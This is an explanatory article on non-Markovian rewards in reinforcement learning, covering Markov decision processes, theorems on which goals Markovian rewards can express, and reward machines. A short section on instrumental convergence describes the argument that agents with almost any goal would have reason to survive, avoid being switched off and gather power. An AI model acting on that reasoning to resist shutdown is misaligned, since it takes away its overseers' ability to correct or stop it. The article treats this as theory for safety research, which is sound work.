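# Non-Markovian rewards in reinforcement learning and what the goals of trained agents range over

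## What does it mean for a reward to depend only on the current state?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. In the standard theory, this number depends only on the agent's current situation, or state, and the action it takes there. Such a reward is called Markovian, after the mathematician Andrey Markov. Many ordinary tasks do not fit this pattern. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Whether a pill at noon is good or bad depends on whether the patient already had one at ten. A reward is non-Markovian when it depends on earlier events that the current state does not record.

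The question of what a reward may depend on resembles one in AI safety about what an agent's goals range over. Some researchers argue that capable agents with almost any goal would try to stay in operation and gather resources. How widely that argument applies depends on whether the goals are preferences over states of the world, sequences of observations, or sequences that also include the agent's own actions.

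### Markov decision processes

The usual model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent is in a state $s$, which describes its situation, and chooses an action $a$. A transition function gives the probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that the next state will be $s'$, and a reward function gives the agent a numerical reward. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent chooses each action in each state.

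In an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot collects empty cans in an office, and its state is just its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery risks running flat, which gives a reward of −3 because somebody has to rescue the robot. The expected reward depends only on the battery level and the chosen action, not on how the battery came to be low.

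The agent's aim in this model is a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the third step from now counts as 0.81. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

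An MDP has the Markov property, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, writes as a single equation. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far, up to and including the current state $s$, and let $p(s', r \mid \cdot)$ be the probability that the next state is $s'$ and the next reward is $r$. Then, for every action $a$,

$$p(s', r \mid h, a) = p(s', r \mid s, a).$$

Once the current state and action are known, the past doesn't help predict the next state or reward. The equation covers both together, but the property can fail for the reward, the transitions, or both, as *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) notes. A process with Markovian transitions and a history-dependent reward is called a non-Markovian reward decision process, or NMRDP. *Learning non-Markovian Decision-Making from State-only Sequences* (2023) defends focusing on this case on the grounds that non-Markovian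 transitions can usually be made Markovian by using a richer description of the state.

### A robot, a kitchen and a flag

Suppose a robot is in a building with two rooms, a hall and a kitchen. At each step it can cross to the other room or stay where it is. It starts in the hall and earns a reward of 1 when it enters the kitchen for the second time, which ends the episode. Every other step earns 0.

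If the state is the robot's location, the transitions are Markovian, since crossing from the hall always leads to the kitchen. The reward is non-Markovian, because the same crossing earns 0 on one occasion and 1 on the next. The state, action and next state are identical both times, so no function of those three can produce both rewards.

The reward becomes Markovian if we add one bit to the state, a flag that is off at the start and turns on when the robot first enters the kitchen. Crossing from the hall then earns 1 if the flag is already on and 0 otherwise. The building and the robot's task are the same as before.

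Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on how the state is described. Sutton and Barto likewise treat the Markov property as a restriction on the state rather than on the decision process, in that the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Every reward is Markovian if the state is the entire history. A reward is non-Markovian when it depends on something the chosen state leaves out.

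Thiébaux and colleagues give the general form of this method, which they take from work by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove in the 1990s. The method builds an ordinary MDP whose states are the old states plus enough extra information to determine the reward. Every course of events in the old process then matches exactly one in the new process, with the same probabilities and rewards. A policy for the new process therefore translates into a history-dependent policy for the old one with the same value, so solving the enlarged problem solves the original. Their example resembles the kitchen one. If only the first achievement of a goal earns a reward, the state needs just one extra bit to record whether the goal has already been achieved.

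Adding information to the state makes the state space larger. Each yes-or-no flag doubles the number of possible states. A robot that must visit each of ten rooms, in any order, needs a flag per room, and ten locations with ten flags make 10,240 combinations. It can also be hard to work out by hand which information to add, and Thiébaux and colleagues give that as the reason for automating the translation. Much current work supplies the information with a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks events and records the relevant facts in its own state. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), for example, adds the machine's state to the agent's observation to make the environment Markovian.

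### Why the field settled on Markovian reward

Most algorithms in reinforcement learning estimate values. The value of a state under a policy, $v_\pi(s)$, is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. A return is the next reward plus the discounted remainder, $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, and so

$$
\begin{aligned}
v_\pi(s) &= E_\pi[R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1} \mid S_t = s] \\
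&= \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[r + \gamma E_\pi[G_{t+1} \mid S_{t+1}=s']\bigr] \\
&= \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[r + \gamma v_\pi(s')\bigr].
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is the Bellman equation. It relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it, which breaks a long-run problem into one-step problems. Dynamic programming methods use this structure to pass values back from later states to earlier ones.

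Suppose the robot with its flag crosses between the hall and the kitchen at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the hall with the flag on has a value of 1, because the next crossing earns 1. The kitchen after the first visit is one step earlier, so its value is 0.9. The hall with the flag off is one step before that, so its value is 0.81.

Without the flag, the derivation fails at its second line. That line assumes that the probabilities of the reward $r$ depend only on the current state and action, and that the expected future return depends only on the next state. Neither assumption holds here. Crossing from the hall earns 0 or 1 depending on the past, and the hall is worth 0.81 to a robot that hasn't visited the kitchen but 1 to a robot that has visited it once, so $v_\pi(\text{hall})$ has no single value.

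This can also lead to the wrong action. Suppose a charging dock off the hall pays 0.85 and ends the episode. A robot that has not yet visited the kitchen should take the dock, since 0.85 is more than 0.81, but a robot that has been there once should cross and collect 1. A rule based only on location can't get both cases right. As *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021) notes, state values are no longer suitable once reward depends on history, and a policy must then map histories to actions.

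A Bellman equation is still valid with a history $h$ in place of the state, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. An agent with two actions and two possible observations can have up to $4^{20}$ different histories after twenty steps, about a trillion. No history recurs within an episode, because the history gets longer at every step. This makes it hard to use methods that estimate a value by averaging over many visits to the same state. In *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026), putting the history into the state likewise restores the Markov property but makes the set of states grow with time.

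Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give this explosion as one reason for studying Markovian reward, and doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. They add that economics, biology and psychology tend to treat reward as the immediate worth of a state of affairs, and that Markovian reward is standard in reinforcement learning. Their definition of Markovian reward is slightly wider than "current state" suggests, because the reward may depend on the state, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state, but not on anything earlier.

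According to the 2023 paper on state-only sequences, the Markov assumption also supports proofs that temporal-difference learning, which updates each value estimate from the next one, converges. The paper calls the reliability of these methods without the assumption an open problem.

The case for Markovian rewards is largely that they are very convenient, which is not evidence that the tasks people care about have this form. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) suggests that history-dependent tasks may be more common in practice. It is a separate question whether a Markovian reward can represent every goal, as the reward hypothesis is often taken to imply.

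### Observations, histories and what a goal ranks

So far the robot has known its full state, but an agent often has only an observation, the part of the state that its sensors detect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a robot with a camera but no speedometer. Two identical images can go with different velocities, and the same action then leads to different results. The kitchen flag can be hidden in the same way. Suppose a lamp in the basement lights up after the robot first visits the kitchen. The state of the building now records the visit, so the reward is Markovian relative to that state, but a robot that cannot see the lamp has to remember whether it has visited the kitchen.

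A history is the sequence of observations and actions up to a given moment. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) writes it as a list of action–observation pairs, and notes that the observation can include the reward if the agent receives it as a signal. In the most general setting, such as the one in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the next observation and the reward may both depend on the whole history.

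These definitions allow for different goal domains, where a goal domain is the set of things that a goal ranks. A goal over states might favour states in which the kitchen is clean. A goal over observation histories might favour seeing the kitchen, then the hall, then the kitchen again. A goal over action-observation histories can also distinguish between action sequences that produce the same observations. For example, if the kitchen door is locked, the robot sees the hall whether it chooses "cross" or "stay", but the goal can still rank one above the other.

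The domains differ a good deal in size. With two observations that fully reveal two states, two actions and three steps, there are 2 states, 8 observation histories and 64 action-observation histories. A "goal over states" can still rank whole sequences of states when rewards accumulate. The reward function scores each state and the return is the discounted sum of those scores, so the goal can rank sequences only in ways that such a sum can produce.

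A utility function represents a ranking of outcomes by giving each one a number, higher for better. The outcomes may be states or histories of either sort. An agent that maximises expected utility weights each number by the probability of its outcome. A single utility, such as 4.3, has meaning only in comparison with the others. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recall von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result that multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the preferences unchanged.

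### Task, training reward and learned goal

People use the word "goal" for three things that can differ: the task the designer has in mind, the reward used in training, and whatever the trained agent favours. Abel and colleagues separate the task from the reward with a story about a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice must first decide what she wants from Bob and then find a reward function that conveys it. She can fail at the second step even when she knows exactly what she wants. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game.

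The training reward is the signal that updates the agent. Sutton and Barto say that the agent always learns to maximise its reward, which makes the learned goal and the training reward sound like the same thing. The alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward strengthens some of the computations inside a network during training. Reward for picking up trash reinforces whatever led the agent to recognise trash and go after it, but the resulting agent need not value reward. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx finds that theories of the human mind similarly give reward two roles, as the source of update signals and as what a person ultimately tries to achieve. He proposes separating the roles by treating reward signals as evidence about a different quantity, which the mind aims at.

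A training reward that depends on history does not by itself establish that the trained robot has a goal over histories. Suppose the designer wants the robot to look in on the stove and check it again later, and the robot receives the training reward when it enters the kitchen a second time. A robot that has learned to cross back and forth would receive all of that reward, as would one that favours second visits or one that has no goal, only a habit of going through doors.

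### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ends. The standard statement, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that some ends raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His leading example is survival. An agent whose goal lies some way in the future can often do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. Power is another candidate. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, lists several attempts to turn the idea into theorems, though he criticizes how they have been used.

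The claim that most goals give an agent reason to avoid being switched off depends on which goals are counted. If goals rank only what happens in the world, an agent that stays on can reach more outcomes than one that lets itself be switched off, so an arbitrarily chosen favourite outcome is more likely to be one that requires staying on. If goals also rank the agent's own actions, then even actions that have no effect create different histories, and being switched off may leave as many histories open as staying on. Because the argument is about the trained agent's goals, what the training reward ranges over matters only to the extent that training leads the agent's goals to range over the same things.

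## Which goals can a Markovian reward express, and which can it not?

Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook quoted above, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number that an agent receives. Much of the research in reinforcement learning assumes this claim, known as the reward hypothesis. The hypothesis doesn't specify what the reward may depend on. Since 2021 several groups have proved results about which goals a Markovian reward can represent, and the answer depends on how "goal" is defined.

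If a goal only specifies one way of behaving, there is always a Markovian reward that expresses it. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) construct one for any deterministic policy by giving +1 for the action the policy would take in the current state and −1 for any other action. Such a reward may not exist if the goal also compares other ways of behaving.

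### Three types of task

Abel and colleagues consider three things a designer might mean by a task. The first is a set of acceptable policies, which sorts all policies into good and bad. The second is a policy ordering, which ranks policies and may leave some pairs unranked. The third is a trajectory ordering, which ranks fixed-length sequences of states and actions. With a trajectory ordering, a designer can ask a robot to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a subgoal in under twenty.

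The environment's states, actions, transitions and discount factor are fixed, and the designer chooses only the reward. A reward realises a set of acceptable policies if every acceptable policy is optimal from the starting state and every other policy is worse. Under a looser standard, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. A reward realises an ordering of policies if their values follow the designer's order, and an ordering of trajectories if their returns do.

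Their main negative result, Theorem 4.1, is that for each type of task, some environments have tasks of that type that no Markovian reward realises. Abel and Ho later restate this informally as a claim about every finite environment. That is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, a designer can make any set of actions optimal by giving those actions a reward of 1 and the rest 0.

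### Opposite actions in two rooms

The proof uses a small example. Suppose a robot on a track alternates between a hall and a kitchen regardless of its actions. In each room it can beep (action 1) or stay silent (action 2). The designer wants it to beep in exactly one of the two rooms. Write 12 for the policy of beeping in the hall and staying silent in the kitchen, and $V_{12}$ for its value, and likewise for the other three policies. The acceptable policies are 12 and 21.

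Let $d_H$ and $d_K$ be the discounted numbers of visits to the hall and the kitchen. If the robot starts in the hall and $\gamma = 0.9$, these are about 5.26 and 4.74. They are the same for all four policies, because the robot's actions don't affect where it goes. The value of a policy is therefore

$$V_{ij} = d_H R(\text{hall}, i) + d_K R(\text{kitchen}, j).$$

Adding the values of the two acceptable policies gives

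$$
\begin{aligned}
V_{12} + V_{21} &= d_H[R(\text{hall},1) + R(\text{hall},2)] + d_K[R(\text{kitchen},1) + R(\text{kitchen},2)] \\
&= V_{11} + V_{22}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose that policies 12 and 21 are both optimal, with value $v$. Then $V_{11} + V_{22} = 2v$. Neither $V_{11}$ nor $V_{22}$ can exceed $v$, so both equal $v$, and all four policies are optimal. The looser standard can't be met either, because two numbers can't both be larger than two others if the pairs have the same sum. The same argument applies to the trajectory ordering that puts the two mixed sequences of actions above the two uniform ones.

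The right action in the kitchen depends on what the robot does in the hall, but a Markovian reward scores each room separately. A similar problem arises if the task is to always move in the same direction on a grid and the state is just the robot's position. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal wherever the robot is, then left and up are both optimal moves in every cell, so a robot that zigzags between them does equally well.

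A less troubling counterexample involves a room the robot can never reach. A designer cannot make one policy better than another that differs from it only in that room. Abel and colleagues count ranking one above the other as an inexpressible task, but both policies always produce the same behaviour.

### Testing whether a reward exists

A computer can check whether a given task has a Markovian reward. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take a particular action in a particular state. The weights are known, so the requirements on the rewards are linear equations and inequalities, which a linear program can solve.

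Given a set of acceptable policies, the program requires them all to have equal value. Every neighbouring policy, meaning an unacceptable one that differs from an acceptable one in a single state, must be worse by at least a margin $\epsilon$, which the program makes as large as possible. If the largest margin is positive, the program has found a suitable reward, and otherwise none exists. Checking the neighbours is enough because any policy can reach an optimal one by improving its action in one state at a time. For a bad policy, this path must pass through a neighbour of the acceptable set.

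The test runs in polynomial time if the rewards may be any real numbers. If they must come from a fixed finite list, such as 0 and 1, the corresponding problem for policy orderings is NP-hard. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

They also ran the test on random tasks, with 200 sets of acceptable policies for each data point. By default the environments had four states and three actions, which gives 81 deterministic policies. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed. In nearly all conditions, some of the tasks had no Markovian reward. The share that had one was higher under the looser standard and fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This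 is good evidence that the failures also occur outside specially built examples. It is weak evidence of how often they affect tasks that people want done, because few people would ask for a random set of policies.

### Goals as preferences over histories

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines a goal as a ranking of histories and of lotteries over histories, where a lottery yields one history or another with given probabilities. The definition doesn't mention policies or an environment. The environment only limits which histories can occur. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time step onwards, the lottery over histories it produces always ranks at least as high as the other's.

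They begin with von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms of rational preference:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- Independence: if $A$ is better than $B$, then a chance of $A$ and otherwise $C$ is better than the same chance of $B$ and otherwise $C$.
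- Continuity: if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

A ranking that satisfies all four has a utility function $u$ such that better lotteries have higher expected utility. This is already enough for the reward hypothesis if the reward may depend on the whole history. Let $h \cdot t$ be the history $h$ followed by the transition $t$, here an observation and an action, and define

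$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

Each reward is the change in utility from the latest transition. When the rewards are added up over a history, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. The drawback is that computing a reward may require remembering the entire history.

A Markovian reward needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Let $t \cdot A$ be the lottery $A$ with the transition $t$ placed in front of every history, and let $\gamma(t)$ be a number between 0 and 1 that may differ between transitions. The axiom is that, for all $A$, $B$ and $t$,

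$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

where $\sim$ means "equally good". Taking expected utilities, multiplying by $1+\gamma(t)$ and rearranging gives

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

In words, putting the same transition in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. The equation also means that $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)u(A)$ has the same value whatever $A$ is. That value depends only on $t$, so we can call it $r(t)$. With the utility of the empty history set to 0, every history $h$ then satisfies

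$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking has a utility function of this form if and only if it satisfies all five axioms. If $\gamma(t)$ is the same for every transition, the utility is the ordinary discounted return.

The care robot's pill task violates the fifth axiom. Suppose the robot has two chances to give a pill, and the utility is 1 if the patient gets exactly one pill and 0 otherwise. Taken alone, "pill" has utility 1 and "no pill" has utility 0, a difference of +1. After an earlier pill, "pill" gives a total utility of 0 and "no pill" gives 1, a difference of −1. The axiom would therefore require $\gamma(\text{pill}) = -1$, which is not allowed. The history-based formula can represent this utility by giving +1 for the first pill and −1 for the second.

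A Markovian reward cannot express the beeping robot's goal for the same reason, because beeping in the kitchen is better after silence in the hall and worse after a beep there. Even a ranking of histories cannot express the goal about the unreachable room, because two policies that differ only in that room produce the same histories.

### From whole routes to final states

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how the utility function gets simpler as the conditions on preferences get stricter. They start with memorylessness, which means that preferences between possible futures don't depend on how the agent reached its current state. Memorylessness and the four standard axioms together imply that each transition has a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. The multiplier may be greater than 1, so a transition can make later events matter more. Bowling and colleagues prove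 that memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom if $\gamma(t)$ may be any non-negative number.

A stricter condition, additivity, sets every multiplier to 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards. Path-obliviousness is stricter still, and makes utility depend only on the starting and final states. The utility of a trajectory from $s$ to $s'$ is then $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$, where $\phi$ assigns each state a score. Winning at chess meets this condition, but gymnastics doesn't, because the judges score the whole routine.

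A Markovian reward can express a goal over actions rather than states. For example, a reward of 1 for every left turn is Markovian if the reward may depend on the action, and it can rank one action sequence above another even when both produce the same observations.

### Several objectives, risk and what is possible

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study kinds of task that come up in practice. They treat a task as a ranking of all policies. They argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward should also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

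Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can replace several only if some weighted sum of them would work. Suppose a robot collects cans and bottles, and we judge it by whichever total is lower. One policy collects 10 cans, another collects 10 bottles, a balanced policy collects 4 of each, and an idle policy collects nothing. The balanced policy is best by this measure. With weights $w_c$ and $w_b$, it scores $4(w_c + w_b)$, which must be above 0 to beat the idle policy. But the two specialist policies score $10w_c$ and $10w_b$, which average $5(w_c + w_b)$, so at least one of them beats the balanced policy. A single reward function also cannot express strict priorities among objectives, apart from degenerate cases. Nor can it express the goal of maximising the number of objectives that reach a threshold, or of maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another.

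Risk aversion is a problem for Markovian rewards even when there is only one objective. Someone might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this with a utility function that flattens out, such as the square root of the amount. Skalse and Abate show that for $\gamma \geq 0.5$, if two Markovian rewards rank all infinite trajectories the same way, the return of one is a positive multiple of the other's return plus a constant. Taking the square root of the return keeps the order of the trajectories but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so the result can't be the return of any Markovian reward. Skalse and Abate's result can fail in particular environments, such as a tree, where each state can be reached by only one route and the state therefore determines the history.

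Skalse and Abate also introduce modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do rather than on what it does, such as "always stay able to return to the starting point". If the designer knows a building's layout, they can express this goal by penalising entry to rooms that have no way back. Every modal task has an equivalent Markovian reward in a given environment, but no single reward works in all environments unless the task's dependence on what is possible makes no real difference. Skalse and Abate consider this a serious limitation, because people use reinforcement learning largely for environments that they can't describe in advance. They add that a robot trained to avoid risky states, and not just unsafe ones, might cope better with errors in the simulation it was trained in.

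### When objectives discount the future differently

A weighted sum can fail too, if the objectives place different weights on the future. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play pays 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work pays 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives these values:

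| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent recalculates each day, it always finds it best to play that day and start working the next. It therefore never starts working, and ends up with the worst of the four outcomes.

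Pitis proves that the problem is general. The proof assumes that each objective and the combined preference satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions agree with tomorrow's. It also assumes that two options that are equally good under every objective are equally good under the combination. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values. If two policies are equally good for play but not for work, any difference in their combined value comes from work, so delaying both policies by a day must shrink that difference by work's discount factor. The same argument for two policies that are equally good for work but not for play shows that the combination must have play's discount factor, which is impossible if the two factors differ.

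Pitis proposes adding one number per objective to the state. In this example, the state only needs to include the current weight of play relative to work, which is multiplied by 5/9 each day. On the second day, another day of play followed by work is worth about 2.98, compared with 3.00 for starting work immediately, so the agent keeps to its plan. The drawback is that the patient objective gradually comes to dominate. After a week, play has less than 2 percent of its original relative weight, which is awkward if the objectives belong to different people or generations. Pitis also discusses a method that is fairer to later generations but gives up some consistency over time.

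### What a richer state repairs

The designer could avoid many of these limits by adding the missing information to the state, like the kitchen flag. The beeping robot's task becomes Markovian if the state includes the robot's previous action, since the reward can then be 1 whenever the current action differs from the previous one. For the goal of moving in a constant direction, the state must include the last direction so that the reward can penalize a change. For the risk-averse agent, the state must include the total reward so far and, if rewards are discounted, the time.

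Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that they take the environment as given, and that once rewards may depend on history, it is no longer clear whether the state space should change too. That is a fair way to set up the problem, but if the state may change, the history-based formula gives a Markovian reward for any goal that has a utility function over histories. In a second version of their theory, Bowling and colleagues also let the designer observe more than the agent, like someone who can see the basement lamp when the robot can't.

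Extra memory does not help with goals that have no utility function over histories. Suppose a courier robot must make as many deliveries as possible on average, while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above. Plan $A$ makes 1 delivery with a safety score of 0, and plan $B$ makes 10 with a score of −1. $A$ is better, because $B$ breaks the safety rule. Now let plan $C$ make no deliveries and score 1 for safety. An even chance of $B$ or $C$ averages 5 deliveries with a safety score of 0, while an even chance of $A$ or $C$ averages half a delivery. The mixture with $B$ is now better, which violates independence. The constraint applies to an average over many possible histories, so remembering more about a single history cannot capture it. Extra memory also does not help if the can-and-bottle robot is judged by the lower of its two expected totals.

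Penalties for variance raise a similar problem. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If the penalty is large, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They trace the failure to the fifth axiom and point out that adding information to the state overcomes it. The added information makes the best policy available, but it doesn't reproduce the full ranking. Suppose we score lotteries by their mean minus their variance. A certain 0 scores 0 and a certain 2 scores 2. An even chance of either has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores 0, but an expected utility would have to put it halfway between the two certain outcomes.

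A reward that depends only on the history also cannot express modal tasks across environments. A robot can have exactly the same history in two buildings even though only one has a way back from the room it is in. The reward must then be the same in both.

The completeness axiom excludes another group of goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice. A reward function has to put such values on one scale, even if the person whose goal it is meant to represent has no view about how they compare. The paper recommends keeping reward but being open to other ways of describing goals.

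Abel and Ho list several of these alternatives as more expressive than Markovian reward: average reward, constraints, strict priorities, risk-sensitive objectives and satisficing (aiming for good enough). They leave out distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of returns rather than only the mean, because it can represent only the same preferences as Markovian reward. The comparison depends partly on what is held fixed. Bowling and colleagues treat average reward as a Markovian case with a discount factor of 1, whereas the 2021 theorem applies to a given discount factor. Abel and Ho also list temporal logic and small programs that compute rewards, two languages that can describe how events unfold over time.

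## How do reward machines make a history-dependent reward usable?

To train an agent on a history-dependent reward, a designer needs a compact record of the past events that affect the reward. A reward machine keeps this record in its own state and outputs the reward.

The approach began in planning, where Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove introduced the NMRDP in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). Adding information to the state turns an NMRDP into an equivalent MDP, but doing less work in the translation can mean more work in solving the MDP. The 1996 method looks for the smallest equivalent MDP, which requires heavy preprocessing. A 1997 method by the same three researchers is fast but cruder, and suits planning algorithms that can ignore irrelevant information. Thiébaux and colleagues add the extra states only as the planner's search reaches them. All three methods start from a formula in temporal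 logic, whereas a designer can write a reward machine directly as a set of states and transitions.

### The parts of a reward machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that somebody has to program a reward function, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. They proposed the reward machine as a way of exposing that structure. It works with the following parts:

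- a finite set $U$ of machine states, including an initial state $u_0$
- a set of propositions about events, such as "the robot is at the coffee machine"
- a labelling function $L$, which gives the set of propositions that are true after each step
- a transition function $\delta_u$, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the label
- a reward output $\delta_r$

A simple reward machine outputs a number. The general version outputs an ordinary Markovian reward function, so it can switch reward functions as the task progresses.

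The 2018 paper bases the label on the state that the agent has just reached. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, let it depend on the previous state and the action as well. The machine can then reward a robot for knocking before it enters a room, even if the knock changes nothing in the environment. A simple machine whose labels depend only on states can't do this, because it gives the same rewards to any two histories that pass through the same states.

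### Fetching coffee

The running example in both papers is a robot in an office building. It picks up coffee at one location and delivers it by reaching the office, and it breaks any decoration that it steps on. The robot earns 1 for delivering coffee without breaking anything. The machine for this task has four states:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: no coffee yet | coffee | $u_1$ | 0 |
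| | decoration | $u_2$ | 0 |
| | neither | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$: has coffee | office | $u_3$ | 1 |
| | decoration | $u_2$ | 0 |
| | neither | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_2$: decoration broken | any | $u_2$ | 0 |
| $u_3$: coffee delivered | any | $u_3$ | 0 |

Suppose one robot gets coffee, steps into the corridor and then enters the office. The machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$, stays there for a step and then moves to $u_3$, so the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. A second robot steps on a decoration, moves into the corridor and then enters the office. The machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_2$ and stays there, so all three rewards are 0. Both robots finish by walking from the same corridor into the same office, so a reward based only on location and action would be the same for both on that last step.

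### The product process

The product process treats the environment and the machine as a single system. Its states are pairs $\langle s, u \rangle$ of an environment state and a machine state, and its transition probabilities are

$$
p'(\langle s', u' \rangle \mid \langle s, u \rangle, a) =
\begin{cases}
p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
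$$

All of the randomness comes from the environment, because the current machine state and the label determine the next machine state.

Take a small building in which a corridor leads to a coffee room, an office and a gallery whose decoration the robot can't avoid. Four places and four machine states make 16 pairs. If the robot starts in the corridor and delivery ends the episode, it can reach only nine of them. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the corridor has these values under the best policy:

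| Pair | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| corridor, $u_0$ | coffee room, corridor, office | 0.81 |
| corridor, $u_1$ | office | 1 |
| corridor, $u_2$ | none earns anything | 0 |

Like the hall in the kitchen example, the corridor alone has no single value, but each pair of the corridor and a machine state does. The step from corridor to office earns 1 in $u_1$ and 0 in the other machine states, so the reward is Markovian in the product process. The larger set of states also matters for theorems about instrumental convergence, which depend on how many outcomes the agent can still reach.

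Ordinary learning algorithms work on the product process without modification. Q-learning, for example, estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and acting optimally afterwards. After a step from $x$ to $x'$ with reward $r$, it moves its estimate part of the way towards a new target:

$$q(x,a) \leftarrow q(x,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(x',a') - q(x,a)\bigr].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. For a task with a reward machine, $x$ is the pair $\langle s, u \rangle$. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) prove convergence for their own variant by constructing this product and applying the standard Q-learning theorem. The theorem requires bounded rewards, a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, and infinitely many visits to every combination of state and action.

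### One experience, several updates

An agent that knows how the machine works can learn faster. The algorithm in the 2018 paper, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), keeps a separate table of estimates $q_u$ for each machine state. After each step from $s$ to $s'$, it goes through every machine state $u$ and works out the next state $u'$ and the reward $r$ that would have followed from $u$. It then updates all of the tables:

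$$q_u(s,a) \leftarrow q_u(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_{u'}(s',a') - q_u(s,a)\bigr].$$

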